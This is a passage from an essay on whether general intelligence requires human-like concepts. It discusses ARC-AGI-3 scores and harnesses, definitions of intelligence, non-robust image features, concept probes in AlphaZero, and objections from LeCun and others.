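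The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. People can solve all 135 games, 25 of which are public.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent built for such games, gives the formula for a game with $L$ levels of which the model completes the first $k$:

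$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, s_l,\ \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\Big), \qquad s_l = \min\big(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\big)$$

Here $s_l$ is the model's efficiency on level $l$, $h_l$ is the number of actions people need to complete it, and $a_l$ is the number the model needs. Suppose a model completes two of three levels, the first with as many actions as people and the second with twice as many. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/6, or 25 per cent. A model that completes every level but needs ten times as many actions as people scores 1 per cent, so a model with a very low score may still complete levels.

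| Model (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the March release | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at release.

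A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains the two versions. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

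The size of the gap led to a dispute over what the benchmark measures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This distinction seems right, because in an earlier test Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game it had a handmade harness for and 0 on an unfamiliar game.

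The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Memory evidently matters a great deal. But the title overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with similar settings. The standard harness is better for comparing models, and the second is better for finding out what Astra can do.

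When its reasoning was preserved, Astra finished 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished that level. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people deal with. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the September figures.

### Concept, substitute rule or training

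Astra must have worked out how unfamiliar games behave from little experience of them. It can't have memorised the games, since ARC Prize tested it on unpublished ones, and trying every action would have ruined its score. This is a strong result for applying concepts to new cases. However, the score counts only actions in the game, so a model can still search through thousands of possible rules in its reasoning before it makes a move, while a person probably considers a handful.

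The score doesn't show whether Astra uses the same rules people would, but its notes offer some evidence. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and planned to extend one and retract another. A person might describe the game the same way, though probably without the coordinates. However, ARC Prize selected these examples. A better test would compare Astra's notes with people's descriptions of the same games, as researchers did with the rules for ConceptARC.

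Training on similar material can also raise a score, even if the test items are new. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved far less over its predecessor. In a game with common mechanics, its output gave the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what training material Anthropic used.

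ConceptARC at Scale provides clearer evidence because the researchers controlled the training. They trained a small network from scratch on the examples from their own puzzles. It got 18 per cent of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77 per cent with 24. The second score was higher than any of the language models' scores, although the network had never seen anything but coloured grids. Enough practice on a puzzle can evidently replace whatever lets a person solve it after three examples.

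Changing a detail that should make no difference can show that a model has learned a substitute for the intended rule. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79 to 65 per cent on these puzzles, and from 23 to 15 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The researchers conclude that models have adapted too closely to the usual digits. But symbols may also be harder for a language model to tell apart, so swapping the digits among themselves would be a better test. If a model's rule is "keep the middle colour", it won't matter whether red is written as 2 or 7.

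## What human-like concepts would show about general intelligence

A model can solve a puzzle using a rule other than the human concept. Whether that counts against the model depends on what "general intelligence" means, and the main definitions treat concepts very differently.

### Three definitions

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent $\pi$ as

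$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. A 3-bit program gives a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit program a weight of 1/1,024, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute the total, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula counts only rewards, so two agents that always earn the same rewards are equally intelligent by this definition, even if only one of them has the concept of a door.

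Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that practice or clever programming can produce skill without intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Concepts help with this, since a learner that already has the concept "middle" needs fewer examples of a puzzle about middles. But a concept that engineers built in is prior knowledge, so skill gained with its help counts for less under Chollet's measure.

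In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, visual processing and memory, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. The scores measure only test performance, so a system could in principle reach 100 per cent using categories that no person has.

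So none of the three definitions makes human-like concepts part of general intelligence. Such concepts would be necessary only if a system couldn't earn the rewards, learn efficiently or pass the tests without them, which is an empirical question.

### The case for necessity

Brenden Lake and colleagues made an influential case for human-like concepts in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have to retrain. Lake and colleagues argue that people do better because they come to the game expecting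 objects to persist and agents to have goals, and because they build causal models and recombine old concepts into new ones.

This argument is good if intelligence means efficient learning. But it shows only that human-like concepts are one way to learn quickly; it doesn't show that they are the only way. The gap in learning efficiency between people and models has also narrowed. GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person, although it had learned from vastly more text and training than any player had.

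Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, claim more directly that AGI requires concepts. In their account, a system has to store each thing and action as a list of attributes, such as the speed and height of a bouncing ball. It can then compare things, group them, and form more abstract concepts from the groups. They think language models fall short in three ways:

- Their lists of numbers come from which words occur together, and not from features of real things.
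- Every list has the same length, however simple or complex the concept.
- The lists don't change permanently while people use the model.

The last point is still a limitation, and it fits GPT-5's near-zero score for storing memories. The other two are less convincing. Text carries some information about how the world is arranged, as the work on colours and Othello boards shows. And a network's fixed number of units doesn't determine its number of features, because it can store more features than it has units.

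Voss and Jovanović also present a test of their own system, Aigo. They gave it 419 simple statements, for example that Tina wants a dog and a cat and then that she only wants a cat, and asked 737 questions. Aigo answered 89 per cent correctly, Claude 2 answered 35 per cent and GPT-4 less than 1 per cent. Aigo's developers designed and graded the test themselves, and they say GPT-4 was unable to perform it at all. The test mainly measures whether a system keeps track of changing facts, so it is weak evidence that concepts explain Aigo's higher score.

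Voss and Jovanović require a system to have concepts, meaning adaptable categories connected to real features. Even if they are right, this doesn't establish premise 1 of the argument to AGI, because premise 1 requires the concepts to be like ours.

### Useful features that people don't notice

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that some categories can be useful without being human. They altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but an image classifier changed its answer, for example from dog to cat. They then gave each altered picture the classifier's wrong label and trained a second network only on these pictures. Although the training labels looked wrong to people, the second network did reliably well on ordinary photographs and recognised real cats as cats.

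The second network must have learned this from the faint patterns, because the visible shapes belonged to the wrong animals. The patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. In a companion experiment, the researchers built a training set without such patterns, so that networks had to rely on features that people recognise. These networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

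Eric Wallace replied that the wrong labels came from a classifier trained on correct labels, so knowledge may have passed from that classifier to the second network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that only the faint patterns could have carried that knowledge. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) also credits commenters with experiments that replicated and extended the results, including some that made useful patterns of this kind visible.

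These patterns may still not be worth calling concepts. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose work Freiesleben discusses, suggests that some may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. This can mislead a listener into thinking the horn has changed, but anyone who understands the cause can use the drop to work out the train's speed. Similarly, a faint pattern in cat photographs might predict "cat" but mislead anyone who took it for a property of cats.

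Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than concepts they do. If he is right, a system could become very capable with categories that only partly overlap with ours. But the experiments tested how models name photographs, and they don't show that concepts people don't use would also support planning or explanation.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

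DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it plays chess far better than any person and learned only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It isn't a generative model of the kind Bau studied, but it can show whether a very capable system needs human concepts in its domain.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for such concepts. Some came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers had built in human chess knowledge. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves. One of the simplest concepts is whether a player still has both bishops. The researchers fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

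Many human concepts appeared in AlphaZero, mostly after about 32,000 of its million training steps. This is good evidence that some human categories are useful for the task itself, since AlphaZero was given no human games, labels or captions. However, the task was still a human one, because people invented chess.

For some concepts, the match got worse later in training. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's, then less so. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's count of material (the value of the pieces on the board) also became harder to read from the later layers. A lower match doesn't necessarily mean a worse concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White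 could capture the black queen. AlphaZero's activations may already have reflected the capture.

The probes are limited because Stockfish's formulas simplify what a grandmaster means by a threat, and because a linear probe can miss a concept that the network stores nonlinearly. McGrath and colleagues also note that their method shows correlation, not causation.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the opposite, concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They took a position, the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, and a worse line that it had considered. Then they looked for a direction $v$ that separates the two:

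$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations $t$ moves into the better and the worse line, and minimising the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries keeps most of those entries at zero. In practice the left side has to be larger by some margin, because otherwise an all-zero $v$ would meet every condition. If one unit is more active throughout the better line and the other units are equally active in both lines, $v$ will point along that unit. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

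The researchers kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system improve at similar positions and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in those of grandmasters. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side where the black king looks weak. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen and slowly began to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage.

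Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried to solve new positions. All four improved, but Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. With only four players, practice or an easier second set of positions could explain part of the gain.

Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles, so they are closer to new uses of human concepts than to something alien. The method also favors such concepts because it discards any that can't be taught. By Freiesleben's standard, a concept becomes human once a single person can use it and communicate about it. The grandmasters could apparently use these concepts, though the researchers found them hard to put into words. Since a concept can become human as soon as one person learns it, being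 human in this sense is a poor candidate for a requirement on the concepts an intelligent system uses.

### Abstraction and concept proxies

Buckner has also proposed a link between networks and human thought that doesn't require their categories to match. Empiricist philosophers held that people get general ideas from experience, but struggled to explain how. A general idea of a triangle has to cover triangles with equal sides and unequal ones, and no single image does both. Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how general ideas can come from experience, through a process he calls transformational abstraction.

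In such a network, one step detects a feature at each position, and a later step keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. If an edge produces the responses (0, 0.9, 0) in one picture and (0.9, 0, 0) in another where it lies slightly to the left, both become 0.9, so the network keeps the edge but loses its exact position. Repeating these steps makes the representation less and less sensitive to differences that don't matter for the category. Buckner argues that the mammalian brain uses the same general kind of mechanism. If so, networks and people share one component of intelligence. Dogs and mice would share it too, so it can't be enough for human-level intelligence.

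Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more cautious. He begins with a modest standard for having concepts that some animals meet. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat can combine its representation of that dog with either category. A parrot called Alex could say whether two unfamiliar objects had the same colour or the same shape. On this view, nobody has just one concept. Having the concept "red" requires also having concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two properties of another sort, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours.

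Boge suspects that networks don't meet even this standard, and proposes that they have functional concept proxies instead. Something is a proxy relative to a set of tasks if it has the same effects as a concept in all of those tasks but not in some task outside the set. For example, a network's proxy for "dog" might let it sort photographs perfectly but lack the connection to legs, ears and fur that a person would use in an unusual case.

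Boge's main reason for doubt is that people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it with others. Students who at first know only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics" gradually link it to diabetes, antibiotics and much else. Boge thinks training a network to reduce one predefined error is unlikely to produce this flexibility. His argument was stronger for the image classifiers he discusses than for current chatbots, which can connect a new word with many others in one conversation. He expected systems with several kinds of input to make it easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts.

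The definition is also very permissive. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there, whereas networks can develop their own. But the idea is practical, because researchers can measure how large the set of tasks a proxy covers is. A potemkin is a proxy that covers definitions but not examples. If the set grew until no failures remained, the difference between a proxy and a concept would matter only to someone who thinks concepts require consciousness.

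Proxies can also work where human concepts don't. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. Boge calls the opposite case the Actually Smart Hans problem, where a network succeeds by using real and general features for which people have no concept. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experiments, but scientists found it hard to say what it had learned. In the argument to AGI, a lack of human concepts can therefore be a sign of a system's strength as well as its weakness.

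### Sufficiency and evidence

Human-like concepts, at least as researchers have measured them, aren't sufficient for general intelligence. The network that Mehta and Bonner trained on eight broad classes matched people's similarity judgments better than every large model they compared it with, but it could do little except sort pictures. Word2Vec can't write a sentence, yet its rankings of how typical different birds and fruits are matched people's rankings better than those of much larger language models.

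In *Making Common Sense*, Browning argues that each kind of intelligence represents what it needs for its tasks and ignores the rest. A system for motorway driving needs to represent lane markings and distances but not the colours of cars. He thinks general intelligence is just a bundle of skills with the rough representations they require. On that view, human-like concepts result from doing what people do, and a system with a few human-like concepts has only the skills that go with them.

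A match could still be evidence of general intelligence without guaranteeing it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often the match occurs in generally intelligent systems than in others:

$$\frac{P(G \mid M)}{P(\neg G \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid G)}{P(M \mid \neg G)} \cdot \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10 per cent probability of being generally intelligent before it takes a test, which it passes if it matches people. If 90 per cent of generally intelligent systems and 60 per cent of other systems would pass, a pass raises that probability only to about 14 per cent. If just 5 per cent of other systems would pass, it rises to 67 per cent.

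Having units that correspond to trees, or matching people's coarse similarity judgments and typicality rankings, is weak evidence of general intelligence, because small and narrow systems also do well on these measures. Applying a concept correctly in many unfamiliar situations is stronger evidence because it is difficult. It would be equally strong evidence if the system used a concept of its own rather than a human one.

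### Two objections to the route

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that today's neural networks are a poor basis for AGI because their inputs and outputs are fixed, their training needs a differentiable objective, and their ability to learn has a limit. He describes AGI as something that would surpass "by far the brightest and most gifted human minds", a definition that no person meets.

The point about fixed inputs and outputs holds for the game-playing programs he discusses. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, at first couldn't handle unfamiliar maps, which human beginners can play without trouble. The point is much weaker for a model that reads and writes text, because text can contain a program, a command to another machine or a move in a game invented after the model was built.

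To show that learning has a limit, Sublime introduces a function $L$ that is positive when a network can handle more problems than its training examples covered. He states that $L$ never decreases as the relative size of the training set $S_X$ grows, and also that it approaches zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_X} \ge 0, \qquad \lim_{S_X \to \infty} L = 0$$

These conditions contradict his own view that networks generalise. A quantity that never falls and ends up at zero can't have been positive before, so under these conditions no network could ever generalise. The informal idea that further training eventually brings smaller gains is plausible for any fixed network, but it doesn't show that the gains stop short of human ability. If the examples covered every problem, there would be nothing left to generalise to, so $L$ would be zero even for a perfect system.

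Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, objects to the training objective. Much of what happens in a video is unpredictable in detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A model that has to predict every pixel spends effort on leaves that it could have spent on the car driving past them. For text, he has argued that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

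$$(1-e)^n,$$

which for an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 tokens is only 37 per cent.

His alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the beginning of a video $x$ and its continuation $y$ into representations $s_x$ and $s_y$. A second network, $P$, predicts one from the other, and training reduces

$$\lVert P(s_x, z) - s_y \rVert^2,$$

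where $z$ stands for whatever the beginning leaves open. Because the error concerns representations and not pixels, the encoder can drop the leaves. It could also cheat by giving every video the same representation, which would make the error zero, so training needs a safeguard against that. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned in this way from more than a million hours of video. After another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects.

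LeCun left Meta to found a company around this approach. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

Progress since 2023 makes sweeping versions of these objections hard to maintain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 in Epoch's 2026 table, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on its September 2026 page about that model. By comparison, the step from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, was about 16 points. Voss and Jovanović's remark that there had been little demonstrable progress toward AGI now looks wrong, as does Sublime's claim that the systems are confined to a narrow range of tasks. LeCun's formula for text assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models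 often notice and correct theirs.

LeCun's point about video holds up better. An index of benchmark scores is weak evidence of everyday physical skill, and the video generators that turned a blue ball into a square had learned pixels without learning mechanics. Stable Diffusion's representations also match human similarity judgments less well than those of an old classifier, which fits his view. But his proposal doesn't support premise 1 either, because a JEPA model would keep whatever helps it predict, whether or not people have a word for it.

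### Whether capability and human-likeness have come apart

Some results suggest that models can become more capable without becoming more like people. If so, human-likeness can't be what drives the gains in capability. More accurate vision models weren't reliably closer to people in their odd-one-out choices, and stronger language models weren't reliably closer in their associations with abstract words. AlphaZero's match with some human concepts fell late in its training.

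Other results show the opposite. Larger language models, for example, give more human-like ratings when asked directly about sensory properties. So more capable models have been more human-like on some measures but not on others. A reasonable guess is that capability and human-likeness rise together at first, because a network with random weights has neither, and that the link weakens once a model has learned the coarse human categories.

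Part of the separation may be an artefact of scoring, because a model that is more accurate than people can't share all their errors. Tests without a correct answer, such as the odd-one-out task, avoid this problem.

Correlations also can't show whether human-likeness contributes to capability. Testing that requires changing how human-like a model is and measuring the effect on its capability, and the two experiments that did so had conflicting results. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained vision models on human similarity judgments, the models usually got better at learning new categories from one example. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the features that people don't notice, accuracy fell. These results would make sense together if human categories help most when examples are scarce and other features help when examples are plentiful. Human-like concepts would then matter more for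 Chollet's definition of intelligence than for Legg and Hutter's.

No published comparison settles the matter for the period in which Epoch's index rose by 41 points. It would need the same tests of human-likeness on models from the whole period, with each score placed between chance and the human ceiling:

$$h = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

An odd-one-out accuracy of 50 per cent, for example, gives an $h$ of 0.49. If $h$ stayed near 0.5 from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, capability would have grown without a rise in $h$. The comparison should include versions of each model from before its training as a chatbot, because training on people's ratings of answers could make a model sound more human without changing how it sorts things. It should also test the concepts by intervention, which outside researchers can't do on closed models.

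A flat result would show that a model can become as capable as GPT-6 Astra without getting closer to human concepts. It wouldn't show that AGI can do without them, because human concepts might provide what the models still lack. A clear fall in $h$ among the most capable models would be stronger evidence against premise 1.

### Communication and inspection

Human concepts would be useful in models even if intelligence doesn't require them. Freiesleben mentions self-driving cars, where engineers need to know that a model brakes for the pedestrian and not for a pattern on the road. One approach, the concept bottleneck, makes a model first predict which human concepts on a list apply to an input and then base its answer only on those predictions. But someone has to label the training data with these concepts.

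These benefits don't depend on how intelligent a system is. A loan formula with three clearly named inputs is easy to inspect but has no intelligence. Shared concepts can also create false confidence. Freiesleben warns that some tools already give users explanations that assume single units stand for human concepts, and these explanations can be wrong even when they are clear.

Where a model's own categories work better than ours, forcing it to use human ones may reduce its accuracy, as it did with the photographs. The chess study suggests teaching the model's concepts to people instead. This worked for four of the world's best players, but chess has fixed rules and a clear measure of success. Scientists who want to learn from AlphaFold2 have no comparable way to check whether they have understood it.
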